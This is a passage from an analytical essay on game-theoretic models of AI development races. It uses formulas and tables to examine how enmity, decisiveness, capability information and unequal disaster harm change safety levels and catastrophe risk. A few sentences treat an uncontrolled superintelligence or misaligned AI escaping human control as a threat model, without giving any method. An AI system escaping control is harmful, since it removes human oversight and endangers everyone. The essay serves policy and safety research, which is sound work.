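Counting the loser's safety level makes the race far more dangerous under the weighted sum, but can make it safer under the other two rules. With independent risks, the result depends heavily on enmity. At an enmity of 1 and a decisiveness of 10, a competitor gains nothing from protecting its rival's victory, so it chooses a safety level of 0.80, the same as when only the winner's level counts. Because the loser can now also cause a disaster, the chance of one rises from 20 to 37 per cent.

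This seriously limits Proposition 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue for including the loser because each test in a race may be dangerous, but a series of dangerous tests looks more like a set of independent risks than a weighted sum. The danger of each test is a reason to count the loser's safety level, but not a reason to give the winner's less weight.

The weighted sum fits better when harm builds up gradually and one side's care can offset the other's carelessness, as with carbon emissions. It would also fit a race with one critical test that either competitor might end up running. A single AI system that escaped human control and could not be stopped would be more like a breach in the dyke.

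## The effect when capabilities are unknown, private or public

When competitors know nothing about capabilities, they all choose the same level of safety, so the risk is the same whichever of them loses. With more knowledge, they choose differently from one another. A strong competitor can take more precautions without falling behind than a weak one can, and the weak one usually loses. Knowledge of capabilities therefore affects both how careful competitors are and how much a careless loser adds to the danger.

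### When only the winner's safety counts

The three information regimes are easiest to compare without luck, because Armstrong and colleagues' formulas then hold exactly. With no information, and with a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9 as in the earlier examples, both competitors choose a safety level of 0.80, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent.

With private information, a competitor of capability x chooses

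s = x / (1 + η)

or complete safety if this is more than 1. The weakest possible competitor takes no precautions, an average one chooses 0.38 and the strongest chooses 0.76. A weak competitor cuts safety because it seldom wins, so the danger of its own technology seldom costs it anything.

When capabilities are private, a competitor gains more by cutting safety than it does with no information. Stronger competitors use some of their advantage to take more precautions, which brings everyone's performance closer together. Capabilities span a range of 1.44, but performances span only 0.68, so a competitor that cuts safety by 0.01 overtakes about 1.5 per cent of possible rivals instead of 0.7 per cent. The chance of disaster is 49 per cent.

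With public information, safety depends on the gap in capability, Δ (delta). The leader chooses Δ/η, or complete safety if this is more than 1, and the laggard chooses 1 − η times the leader's level. If η is 0.9 and the gap is 0.45, the leader chooses 0.5 and the laggard 0.05. The leader has used its whole advantage on safety and only just wins. The laggard could overtake it with the slightest further cut in safety, but would gain nothing, because its own victory would be worth 0.05 to it, the same as the leader's victory (a tenth of 0.5).

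If the gap is 0.9 or more, the leader can take every precaution and still win. If there is no gap, neither competitor takes any precautions. Averaged over all possible gaps, the chance of disaster is again 49 per cent.

The chance of disaster is the same with private and public information here only because of the value of μ. At a μ of 10, it is about 1 per cent with private information and 9 per cent with public information. Armstrong and colleagues explain that, with public information, a race is dangerous when the two competitors are close in capability, and the chance of this falls in proportion to 1/μ. With private information, a race is dangerous when the winner is weak. If luck plays no part, this requires both competitors to be weak, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μ².

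Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for the value of μ above which public information is riskier seems to contain a misprint. At an enmity of 0.9, it gives 2.84, while Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give 1.44. The graph in an August 2023 manuscript of the article matches the older formulas, since it marks the two regimes as equal when luck plays no part.

### How luck changes the ranking

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that competitors with no information never run a greater risk than competitors with private information. Their graphs at extreme values of enmity and μ support the same conclusion when no information is compared with public information, but do not prove it.

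Private and public information are harder to rank. In the published result, public information is riskier than private information only in decisive races. When μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, this means races with an m above about 6. The table shows the chance of disaster on either side of that threshold. The private and public figures for an m of 4 and 7 come from Emery and colleagues' draft. The draft lists an enmity of 0.2 for these figures, but they fit 0.9. The other figures come from the formulas.

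| Decisiveness (m) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | 47% |
| No luck (infinite) | 20% | 49% | 49% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the reversal by two effects of lower decisiveness. The laggard wins more often, which raises the risk because the laggard is usually the less careful competitor. But cutting safety also improves a competitor's chance of winning by less, so competitors cut it less, which lowers the risk.

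Safety increases especially sharply under public information, because the increase comes where the danger is greatest. Two competitors who know they are equal take no precautions when luck plays no part, but they choose a safety level of 0.22 at an m of 10 and 0.56 at an m of 4. Competitors who know they are far apart also have little reason to cut safety, since a small cut will probably not change the winner. With private information, competitors don't know whether the race is close or nearly decided, so weak ones keep cutting safety in the hope that their rival is weak too.

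The private figure at an m of 4 is too high, however, and correcting it removes the reversal there. In their proof, Emery and colleagues add luck to the rival's capability and then let the rival choose its safety level as though it knew the total. The published article uses the same formula. But in the race as both papers describe it, luck comes in only after both competitors have chosen. This discrepancy has no effect without luck, but it matters a good deal at an m of 4. Under the published rule, a competitor of average capability chooses a safety level of about 0.53, but it would do better with a higher one according to the model's own payoff formula.

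A numerical approximation of the equilibrium safety levels gives a risk of roughly 25 per cent under private information, instead of 36 per cent, which is below the 31 per cent under public information. At these values, secrecy still looks safer at an m of 4, and the crossing at an m of 6 does not reliably show when openness helps.

Public information makes some races safer. If μ and enmity are both 0.5 and luck plays no part, the exact formulas give a 67 per cent chance of disaster with public information and 78 per cent with private information. Competitors whose capabilities must be similar gain little from secrecy. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can also use more of its advantage for safety than it could at higher enmity, because the laggard minds losing less.

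### Watching a rival over time

In all of these comparisons, competitors choose once and cannot react to each other, so a competitor that learns something can use it only to adjust its own level of safety. This is partly why ignorance is safest. If a race goes on for some time, competitors can also use what they learn to reward each other's restraint.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that continually adjust their speed, each firm may hold back because it expects the other to respond if it doesn't. They then suppose that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed period before it deploys them. A firm that stops holding back can then build a larger lead before its rival notices, so restraint is harder to sustain. This assumption fits AI companies fairly well, since their internal systems are often ahead of their released ones.

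*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a companion model with a more extreme result, in which firms can stop developing for good and so end any further risk of disaster. If each firm gets only very unreliable news about the other, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival learning of it and stopping in time. Racing forever, which makes disaster certain, can then be an equilibrium. With perfect transparency, no such equilibrium exists.

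These results are consistent with the finding that having no information is safest when competitors choose only once. A competitor is tempted to cut safety when it knows how strong its rival is, but if it can see how its rival acts, it can make its own restraint depend on what the rival does. A competitor that watches its rival usually learns about both strength and conduct.

Competitors also have some control over whether capabilities are unknown, private or public. Emery-Xu and colleagues take this as given and suggest that later work should let competitors disclose information or spy. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish a warning. A warning lets others defend themselves, for example by patching vulnerable software. It also gives a rival reason to think the laboratory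 is ahead, because advanced projects are more likely to find such evidence. The rival then decides whether to speed up its own work.

The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from being chased, so they publish warnings less often, and the rival can't treat a warning as a simple measure of progress. Suppose that 60 per cent of the laboratories with evidence for a warning are far ahead, and that the rival will speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the laboratory it faces is one of them. If the advanced laboratories publish two-thirds as often as the others, exactly half of all warnings come from advanced laboratories. The rival is then indifferent between speeding up and not, and in Ding's equilibrium it speeds up after some warnings and not after others.

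A precaution can thus move a race from private towards public information. In Ding's model, news that a laboratory is ahead makes its rival hurry, whereas in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model a large gap eases the pressure on both sides. The results differ because Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up. Ding notes that news of an insurmountable lead would discourage the rival instead.

### The loser's share with private information

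When the loser's safety level counts too, a competitor with private information has to consider how likely it is to be the loser. Let F(x) be the chance that a competitor of capability x wins. The benefit of slightly more care is the same as in the no-information case, except that it now varies with capability:

V(x) = γ·F(x) + (1 − η)·(1 − γ)·[1 − F(x)]

Proposition 7 in Emery-Xu and colleagues' article gives the equilibrium safety level as

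s(x) = ∫V(c)^a dc / V(x)^a, where a = η / [γ − (1 − η)·(1 − γ)]

The integral adds up V(c)^a over capabilities c from a lower limit up to x, and safety again cannot exceed 1. (With luck, the formula has the same flaw as the one for γ = 1, so the examples below leave luck out.)

Emery-Xu and colleagues say that the expression is too complicated to give much general intuition, and they look at the extremes of enmity instead. Competitors with an enmity of 0 choose complete safety. At an enmity of 1, a competitor gets nothing from its rival's victory, so the second part of V disappears. Without luck, the formula then reduces to

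s(x) = γ·x / (1 + γ)

When γ is 1, each competitor chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, and when γ is 0.5, it chooses a third. The moral-hazard effect therefore reduces each competitor's safety level by a third.

Just below an enmity of 1, the weakest competitors do the opposite and take every precaution. A competitor that is certain to lose can't improve its chances by cutting safety, but its precautions now make its rival's victory safer, and it values that victory a little. Emery and colleagues find a capability below which all competitors choose complete safety, but they assume that safety starts from zero just above it. They concede that a competitor at that point would want to choose more safety, and leave the problem to later work.

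Without luck the problem has a simple solution, which is to start from complete safety at a capability of 0. Solving the model's condition for the best choice from that starting point, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, gives these safety levels:

| Capability | Only the winner counts (γ = 1) | Equal shares (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.72 (average) | 0.38 | 0.32 |
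| 1 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 1.44 (highest) | 0.76 | 0.54 |

Sharing the risk makes the weakest third or so of competitors more careful and the rest less careful. The most careless competitor is now one with a capability of about 0.4, which has enough chance of winning to make the gamble worthwhile, instead of the one with no hope of winning. Because stronger competitors usually win, their reduced care affects the chance of disaster more than the extra care of the weakest does, and that chance rises from 49 to 61 per cent.

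Emery-Xu and colleagues use the term "selection effect" for this shift of risk towards competitors with a better chance of winning. They also use it for a simpler effect that occurs when capabilities are public. The loser tends to be the less capable competitor, which took less care, so giving its safety level more weight raises the risk. From here on, "selection effect" refers only to this simpler effect.

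### The loser's share with public information

The equations for public information have no general solution, so Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate the race. They set μ to 1.44, enmity to 0.9 and m to 5 or 10, and vary γ between 0.5 and 1. In every regime, the risk falls steadily as the winner's share rises. They attribute this to the moral-hazard and selection effects, as they do under private information.

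In Emery and colleagues' simulations of public information, this pattern reverses when γ is below 0.5, a range they consider unrealistic. The reversal is easiest to understand when γ is 0. Suppose the leader takes no precautions and the laggard takes every precaution. The leader almost certainly wins, and because only the loser's safety level counts, there is almost certainly no disaster. The leader has no reason to change, since its own precautions would matter only if it lost. The laggard has no reason to cut safety either, because if it won, safety would depend only on the leader's precautions, and the leader has taken none. So when the capability gap is public, the winner is careless and the loser is careful. This is harmless only if the winner's carelessness does no damage, which is hard to imagine for a technology that is dangerous to use.

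### Separating the two causes

Neither version of the paper measures how much of the extra risk comes from each cause, but a simple comparison within the model does. When enmity is 1, μ is 1.44 and luck plays no part, the chance of avoiding a disaster is γ times what it would be if only the winner's safety counted, whether capabilities are unknown, private or public. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 therefore halves the chance of avoiding a disaster.

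The middle column of this table isolates the moral-hazard effect. It gives the chance of disaster if competitors chose the safety levels they would choose with equal shares, but only the winner's level counted.

| Information regime | Only the winner counts (γ = 1) | New safety levels, winner's only | Equal shares (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 64% | 64% |
| Private | 52% | 68% | 76% |
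| Public | 53% | 53% | 77% |

With no information, the whole increase comes from moral hazard, as both competitors lower their safety level from μ/2 (0.72) to γμ/2 (0.36).

With private information, both causes raise the risk. Every competitor lowers its safety from a half to a third of its capability, which raises the risk from 52 to 68 per cent. The loser is always the less capable competitor, so counting its lower safety level adds another 8 percentage points. This split depends on the order of the calculation. If the loser's level were counted first and the competitors' adjustment second, each cause would add 12 points.

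With public information, moral hazard disappears. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability, the highest it can choose without being overtaken. It would choose the same level whether its precautions had their full effect on the risk or half of it, because a lower level would gain it nothing. The laggard takes no precautions in either case. The risk therefore increases only because half the weight in determining it goes to the laggard, whose safety level is zero.

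Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and wins. With the same behaviour from both, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if only the leader's safety level counts and 75 per cent if both levels count equally.

If the danger comes from moral hazard, a competitor that gained more from its rival's safety might take more care, which would reduce the risk. In this version of the public case, a small change of that kind would not affect the leader's choice, because the threat of being overtaken determines it. The extra danger comes from the laggard, which is careless because a safe defeat is worth nothing to it.

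### Luck brings moral hazard back

Moral hazard disappears from the public case only because luck plays no part. With some luck, a leader that takes a little more care lowers its chance of winning instead of losing for certain. It then has to weigh that lower chance against the benefit of its precautions, and the loser's share reduces that benefit.

The effect is clearest when the two competitors are equally capable and know it. They choose the same safety level, so there is no selection effect. Their safety level follows the no-information formula, except that a small cut in safety now raises the chance of winning at a rate of m/4 instead of d:

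s = 2·[1 − η·(1 − γ)] / (m·η)

or complete safety if this is more than 1. With an enmity of 0.9 and an m of 10, known equals choose 0.22 when only the winner's safety counts and 0.12 when the shares are equal. Their chance of disaster rises from 78 to 88 per cent, and all of the increase comes from moral hazard. Without luck they would take no precautions in either case.

When the competitors are unequal, luck lets both causes operate. Suppose again that the leader is ahead by 0.5 in capability, with an enmity of 0.9 and an m of 10. Solving for both competitors' best choices gives:

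| | Only the winner counts (γ = 1) | Equal shares (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety level | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Laggard's safety level | 0.18 | 0 |
| Leader's chance of winning | 81% | 72% |
| Chance of disaster | 53% | 80% |

The laggard gives up the precautions it had, and the leader cuts its own, partly to stay ahead. If only the winner's level of precaution counted, these changes would raise the risk from 53 to 71 per cent. Selection accounts for the remaining 9 percentage points of the increase. Even a leader with a comfortable advantage can become less careful when it has to share responsibility with a laggard.

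### Enmity and decisiveness

With private information, enmity affects how many points of safety competitors give up when they share the risk, which it did not do with no information. In the examples without luck, moving from γ = 1 to γ = 0.5 adds 12 percentage points to the risk at an enmity of 0.9 and 24 points at an enmity of 1. Much of the difference comes from the weakest competitors. At 0.9 they still value a safe defeat enough to take precautions when they have no hope of winning, but at 1 they place no value on one.

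For public information, Emery-Xu and colleagues plot the risk against enmity with μ set to 0.72, which makes the competitors closer in capability than in the other examples. They compare a race in which m is 5 with one in which luck plays no part, each with a winner's share of 1 and of 0.55. Higher enmity raises the risk in all four cases. The risk rises fastest when luck plays no part and the loser's share is large, and such a race can become extremely dangerous even at fairly low enmity.

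The formula for known equals shows part of the reason. They start to cut safety once enmity exceeds

2 / [m + 2·(1 − γ)]

When m is 5, this threshold is 0.40 if only the winner's safety counts and 0.34 if the winner's share is 0.55. When m is 10, the thresholds are 0.20 and 0.18. Without luck, equal rivals with any enmity above 0 take no precautions, so there is no safe range. Decisiveness therefore reduces precautions among rivals with low enmity more than the loser's share does.

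At the other extreme, with an enmity of 1, no luck and μ still at 0.72, the chance of disaster is 76 per cent when only the winner's safety counts. It rises to 87 per cent when the winner's share is 0.55. The increase is only 11 points because the race was already so dangerous, but the chance of avoiding a disaster falls by almost half, from 24 to 13 per cent.

One part of the effect shrinks as the race becomes more decisive, that is, as m rises. Among known equals who have already cut some safety, sharing the risk lowers the safety level by a further 2·(1 − γ)/m. With equal shares, the fall is 0.20 when m is 5 and 0.10 when m is 10. At an enmity of 0.9, both falls are 45 per cent of the safety level before the risk was shared, because that level was half as high in the more decisive race.

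## When a disaster hurts the loser more than the winner

Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that the loser's carelessness may help cause a disaster, but that the disaster affects every state equally. In practice, it might hurt the loser more. A country that lost the race for advanced AI would have weaker AI to defend itself with and no share of the winner's profits to pay for repairs.

The effect on safety depends on whether the loser can do anything to prevent the disaster. If it can't, fear of the disaster gives a competitor another reason to win, and so to cut safety. If it can, the same fear may make the competitor more careful.

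### Who suffers in published race models

In models of races, a disaster usually harms the winner and loser equally. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, all firms face a common disaster. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft, describes two competitors who repeatedly decide whether to build a technology or wait until they understand it better. A disaster harms both of them.

Other models distribute the harm unevenly, but according to something other than who lost the race. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers advance through a series of rounds. A developer that skips precautions moves faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Its careful rival loses nothing in the main version, but loses some or all of its own gains in a supplement.

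In a short race, it hardly matters how much of the harm falls on the careless developer's rival, because a careful developer that has missed the prize has little left to lose. If careless developers are 50 per cent faster than careful ones, precautions spread only when the risk of disaster is above 78 per cent, however much the rival loses. In a long race, where the income from each round matters more than the final prize, sharing the harm makes carelessness more common. Developers in the model copy whoever is doing better, and a careless developer compares well with a rival that its accidents have also ruined. For example, if a round is worth 4, precautions cost 1 and there is no monitoring, developers that begin carefully and then copy their rival's last move have an advantage over careless ones once the risk exceeds 25 per cent, provided the harm is personal. If the rival loses everything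 too, the risk must exceed 50 per cent.

Even then, the careful rival never loses a larger share of its gains than the developer that caused the disaster. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies compete for a prize of 100, and only the winner risks a setback, which depends on how often it chose unsafe development. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) lets the harm from a disaster differ between competitors, but each competitor suffers the same harm whether it wins or loses.

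Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, leaves unequal costs to later research, but the model shows why they could matter. Two states each decide whether to be the first to deploy an advanced AI. The leader pays an investment cost and, if the AI works, takes the whole prize. If the AI fails, both states lose the same amount. Each state bears that loss whether it leads or follows, so the loss gives it no reason to prefer one over the other, and the size of the disaster doesn't affect when the states deploy.

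When a disaster would hurt one state more than the other, the difference in losses changes how large the prize must be for a state to prefer deploying first. Suppose that the investment costs 10 and the AI works 80 per cent of the time, but otherwise causes a disaster with a loss of 20 for each state affected. If both states would suffer, each prefers to deploy first once the prize is worth more than 12.5. If only the follower would suffer, the threshold falls to 7.5, and if only the leader would, it rises to 17.5. Tan compares shared catastrophe with nuclear deterrence, but deterrence resembles the last case, because a state that strikes first risks retaliation while one that holds back survives.

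In Tan's model, states at the moment of deployment can only decide who deploys the AI, not make it safer. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, competitors choose their own safety levels, so they have a reason to take care even if a disaster would harm both equally.

### Adding unequal harm to the race

A small change to that model, which does not appear in the article, lets the harm depend on who wins. Let a disaster pay the winner a and the loser b, instead of 0 to both. Suppose again that only the winner's safety level counts (γ = 1) and that competitors have no information about capabilities. Competitor 1's expected payoff is then

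u₁ = P₁·[s₁ + (1 − s₁)·a] + P₂·[(1 − η)·s₂ + (1 − s₂)·b]

If competitor 1 raises its safety level slightly and its chance of winning stays the same, it gains P₁·(1 − a) per unit of extra safety, because each disaster it avoids turns a payoff of a into a payoff of 1. But it also gives up some chance of winning, at the rate d. When both competitors choose the same level s, victory is worth more than defeat by

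[s + (1 − s)·a] − [(1 − η)·s + (1 − s)·b] = η·s + (1 − s)·(a − b)

Each competitor wins half the time, so the benefit of a little more safety equals its cost when

½·(1 − a) = d·[η·s + (1 − s)·(a − b)]

Dividing both sides by d, and writing c for 1/(2d), gives

η·s + (1 − s)·(a − b) = c·(1 − a)

Here c = μ/(2·[F(μ) − F(0)]), where F is the luck-adjusted distribution of capability from the earlier formulas. When a and b are both 0, the equation reduces to s = c/η, the result for equal harm.

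The left side is what a competitor gains by winning instead of losing, and the right side reflects what it gains by preventing a disaster of its own. The loser's payoff, b, appears only on the left because a loser whose safety level doesn't count can't prevent the disaster that hurts it.

With μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, c is 0.89 when decisiveness is 5, 0.80 when it is 10 and 0.72 without luck. The equation gives these chances of disaster:

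| Change to the harm from a disaster | m = 5 | m = 10 | No luck (m infinite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (both get 0) | 1% | 11% | 20% |
| Loser suffers 0.2 more | 1% | 15% | 26% |
| Loser suffers 0.4 more | 2% | 21% | 36% |
| Loser suffers 0.6 more | 3% | 34% | 60% |
| Winner suffers 0.2 less | 27% | 38% | 46% |
| Both suffer 0.2 less | 21% | 29% | 36% |
| Both suffer 0.1 more | 0% | 3% | 12% |

### Winning as a refuge

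Extra harm to the loser makes the race more dangerous because a competitor suffers less from its rival's accidents if it wins. It can't make its rival more careful, but it can improve its own chances of winning by cutting safety.

Without luck, the first 0.2 of extra harm to the loser adds about 6 percentage points to the risk of disaster, the next 0.2 adds 10 and the third adds 24. When the extra harm reaches 0.72, competitors take no precautions. The increases grow because winning protects against the extra harm, and this protection becomes more valuable as safety falls. When a disaster harms winner and loser equally, victory becomes less valuable as safety falls, which discourages further cuts. Extra harm to the loser counteracts this effect because defeat also becomes worse as the rival's technology becomes more likely to fail.

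Luck changes the result a great deal. At an m of 5, competitors begin with a risk of only 1 per cent, so they have little reason to seek safety in winning, and even an extra 0.6 of harm to the loser raises the risk to only 3 per cent. By contrast, competitors that know they are equally capable already run a 78 per cent risk at an m of 10 when harm is equal, and an extra 0.2 for the loser is enough to make them abandon precautions altogether.

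A race can also have both a safe and a disastrous equilibrium. If enmity is 0.6 and there is no luck involved, complete safety is an equilibrium however badly a disaster would hurt the loser, because neither competitor expects the other to cause one. But once the extra harm to the loser exceeds 0.72, taking no precautions is also an equilibrium. If the extra harm is 1, the tipping point is a shared safety level of 0.7. Below that level, each competitor fears the other's technology enough to cut its own safety further.

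### Protecting the winner

Shielding the winner from 0.2 of the harm creates the same gap between winner and loser as adding 0.2 to the loser's harm, but it increases the risk more. When luck plays no part, the risk rises to 46 per cent with the shield, compared with 26 per cent with the added harm. In both cases, winning spares a competitor the greater harm of a disaster its rival causes, but the shield also reduces the winner's harm from a disaster it causes itself. This is moral hazard in the insurance sense, because the competitor whose precautions matter escapes part of the loss.

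Much of the added risk comes from reducing the harm a disaster does to the competitors. If both escape 0.2 of the harm, winning offers no extra protection, but the risk still rises to 36 per cent. This reduction in harm is also why shielding the winner remains dangerous when m is 5, where extra harm to the loser has almost no effect.

Shielding the winner from part of the harm also reverses a competitor's preferences. With an enmity of 0.9, a competitor gets a payoff of 0.1 if its rival wins safely. If the competitor wins and causes a disaster but escapes 0.2 of the harm, it gets 0.2. It would therefore rather win and cause a disaster than lose to a safe rival.

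Extra harm to both competitors has the opposite effect. Adding 0.1 to the harm each suffers lowers the risk to 12 per cent, although the total is the same as adding 0.2 to the loser's harm alone. This is because each competitor suffers more from its own accidents, while winning protects it no more than before.

### Democracies, autocracies and the cost of disaster

Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race in which each state has its own payoff from a disaster. This payoff is lower for democracies and does not depend on a state's capability. They suggest that democracies would value avoiding a disaster more highly than autocracies would, since democracies take more care to reduce casualties in military conflict, according to research. Their Proposition 8 is that expected safety rises or stays the same as a disaster becomes worse on average, whatever the competitors know about capabilities.

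This agrees with the last row of the table, but it doesn't carry over to unequal harm. In Proposition 8, a disaster harms a state equally whether it wins or loses. Adding 0.2 to the loser's harm alone also raises the average harm a disaster does to the two competitors, but it makes the race more dangerous.

A democracy's caution also depends on its opponent. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a democracy chooses a lower safety level against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy's corner-cutting. Suppose that a disaster pays a democracy −0.2 and an autocracy 0, that each state knows which kind of rival it faces, and that neither knows anything about capabilities. With an enmity of 0.9, a μ of 1.44 and no luck, the equilibrium safety levels are:

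| Race | Democracy's safety level | Autocracy's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two democracies | 0.96 | – | 4% |
| Democracy against autocracy | 0.92 | 0.88 | 10% |
| Two autocracies | – | 0.80 | 20% |

The democracy lowers its safety by 0.04, as the article predicts. But the autocracy is more careful than it would be against another autocracy, because it is more likely to win against a cautious rival. At these values, the autocracy's gain in safety is twice as large as the democracy's loss.

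*Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. In its model, several players decide how tightly to restrict a risky technology that they will then use against one another. Tighter restrictions make a catastrophe less likely but weaken the technology in the contest. In every equilibrium where nobody chooses at random, all the players adopt the same restrictions, even if they weigh victory against catastrophe differently. Only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels of restriction can last. On this account, replacing one of two equally reckless autocracies with a democracy would not allow tighter restrictions.

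### When the loser can prevent the disaster

So far, the loser has had no control over the disaster that hurts it. If its own safety level also counts, its exposure gives it a reason to take care. Let h be the extra harm to the loser, so that a disaster pays the winner 0 and the loser −h. With γ as the winner's share of the risk, the same steps as before give

η·s + (1 − s)·h = c·[γ + (1 − γ)·(1 − η + h)]

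The extra harm now appears on both sides. On the left it makes winning more of a refuge, by an amount that depends on the chance of disaster, 1 − s. On the right it makes a competitor's precautions more valuable if it loses, by an amount that depends on the loser's share of the risk, 1 − γ. A little more harm to the loser therefore raises safety if

1 − s < c·(1 − γ)

With equal shares and a c of 0.72, this means the chance of disaster must start below 36 per cent. The loser's wish to prevent a disaster outweighs its wish to escape one by winning, but only below that level.

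Substituting the equilibrium safety level simplifies this condition to c > η. At an enmity of 0.6, an extra 0.2 of harm to the loser raises the safety level from 0.84 to 0.94, and an extra 0.27 or so restores complete safety. But at an enmity of 0.9, the same extra 0.2 raises the chance of disaster from 56 to 62 per cent.

The same condition, c > η, makes a race completely safe when only the winner's safety level counts. Extra harm to the loser therefore reduces the danger in races that would have been safe if the loser could not cause a disaster, offsetting some or all of the moral-hazard effect. It adds to the danger when the rivals are more bitter.

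These results use the weighted sum, which suits only some disasters. If each competitor can cause the whole disaster independently, extra harm to the loser gives competitors a much stronger reason to be careful. With a c of 0.72 and an enmity of 0.9, the chance of disaster is 23 per cent when the winner and loser are harmed equally. Adding 0.15 to the loser's harm is enough to make complete safety an equilibrium. Taking no precautions is also an equilibrium, because a competitor that considers a disaster certain would rather be the winner when it happens.

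In two other models, a competitor has more reason for restraint when its own conduct affects the risk. In Ding's model, a laboratory and its rival have separate losses from a single accident. The larger the rival's loss, the less it gains from speeding up, because speeding up makes the accident more likely. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers two competitors that can pause or race. If only the winner's AI can cause doom, mutual pausing is the sole equilibrium only when doom is certain. It becomes the sole equilibrium across a range of high probabilities if a loser's misaligned AI can cause doom too.

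### Which AI disasters would spare the winner?

A loss of control over a very capable AI probably would not hurt the loser more than the winner, so equal harm is a reasonable assumption for this kind of disaster. Roussel and colleagues call loss of control a "public cost", because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten its developer as much as the developer's rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise argues that a state that developed superintelligence in a race would put its own survival and power structure at substantial risk.

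A wave of cyberattacks could hurt the loser more than the winner, because the winner may have better defences. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and the company limited a preview version to about 200 organisations, including the US government. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access, while some early testers, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview.

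Two weeks after the order, the government allowed Anthropic to supply some "trusted" US firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Security leaders had objected that the limits put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The order showed that a leading country can decide who gets the best defensive tools, and that even its allies may have to wait, although it did not follow a disaster and also interrupted access for many American users.

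Economic disruption could also hurt the loser more. If AI replaced large numbers of workers in both countries, the winner could tax the companies that profited and use the money to support the unemployed. The loser would also have high unemployment, but it wouldn't have those profits to tax. The winner's advantage would be smaller if the companies moved their profits abroad or its government chose not to share them.

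How well a winner could protect itself from deliberate misuse depends on the weapon. It could refuse hostile groups access to its AI and prepare defences against anything they built, but these measures would help less against a disease. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention an argument that states have seldom used biological weapons partly because they are quite likely to infect the user. A cyberweapon aimed at one country's power grid is less likely to harm the attacker.

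In most of these cases the winner would keep its AI and much of the prize after the disaster. These cases therefore resemble a shielded winner more than a loser with extra harm, and in the table, shielding the winner is the more dangerous of the two. The exception would be a survivable accident that led governments to ban the technology, since the winner would then lose the prize too.

Competitors also act on expectations that may be wrong. Tan describes a "saviour's trap", in which each developer believes that its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Each then sees winning as a way to avoid disaster, even one that would harm everyone equally. Tan cites Elon Musk, who presented his company xAI as a corrective to AI from competitors such as OpenAI and Google.

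In the earlier example, suppose a state thinks its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of working and its rival's has only a 60 per cent chance. It will want to deploy first once the prize is worth 7.5, the same threshold as if only the follower could suffer. The more it fears a disaster, the lower that threshold falls. Its rival may also think its own AI is the one more likely to work, though they can't both be right.

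## How large the effect is beside the pull of the prize

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a competitor that cuts safety leaves part of the danger to others, but this does harm only because competitors want to win. If decisiveness is 0, a lead in performance is useless, so nobody gains by cutting safety, and both competitors choose complete safety whatever the loser's share of the risk. Comparing the effect of leaving danger to others with the pull of the prize requires a model in which competitors would have some reason to hurry even without a contest.

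*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that laboratories prefer early profits to late ones, so in its model they would hurry a little even if speed won them nothing.

### What a month's delay costs a lab

The model follows N labs through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable, and a lab that spends a larger share reaches the end sooner. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and customers use the rest.

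Speed is dangerous because safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about controlling its AI when it reaches each level of capability. But it also spends longer at each level, exposed to the remaining danger. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 per cent chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

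A catastrophe at any lab ends the future profits of all of them. When N labs move at the same pace, each contributes 1/N of the hazard. With three labs, two-thirds of the danger therefore comes from labs that don't win. This is similar to setting the winner's share of the risk (γ) to one-third, except that the hazards combine like independent risks rather than as a weighted sum.

If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. Five quantities determine whether a lab will accept a delay:

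- V, the value of a month, is how much the cumulative hazard would fall if every lab took one month longer. (It has nothing to do with the V(x) in the earlier formula for private information.)
- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its expected profits that a lab loses by waiting a month.
- κ (kappa) measures how much the contest rewards speed. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ.
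- π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, Π/(Π + N·B).

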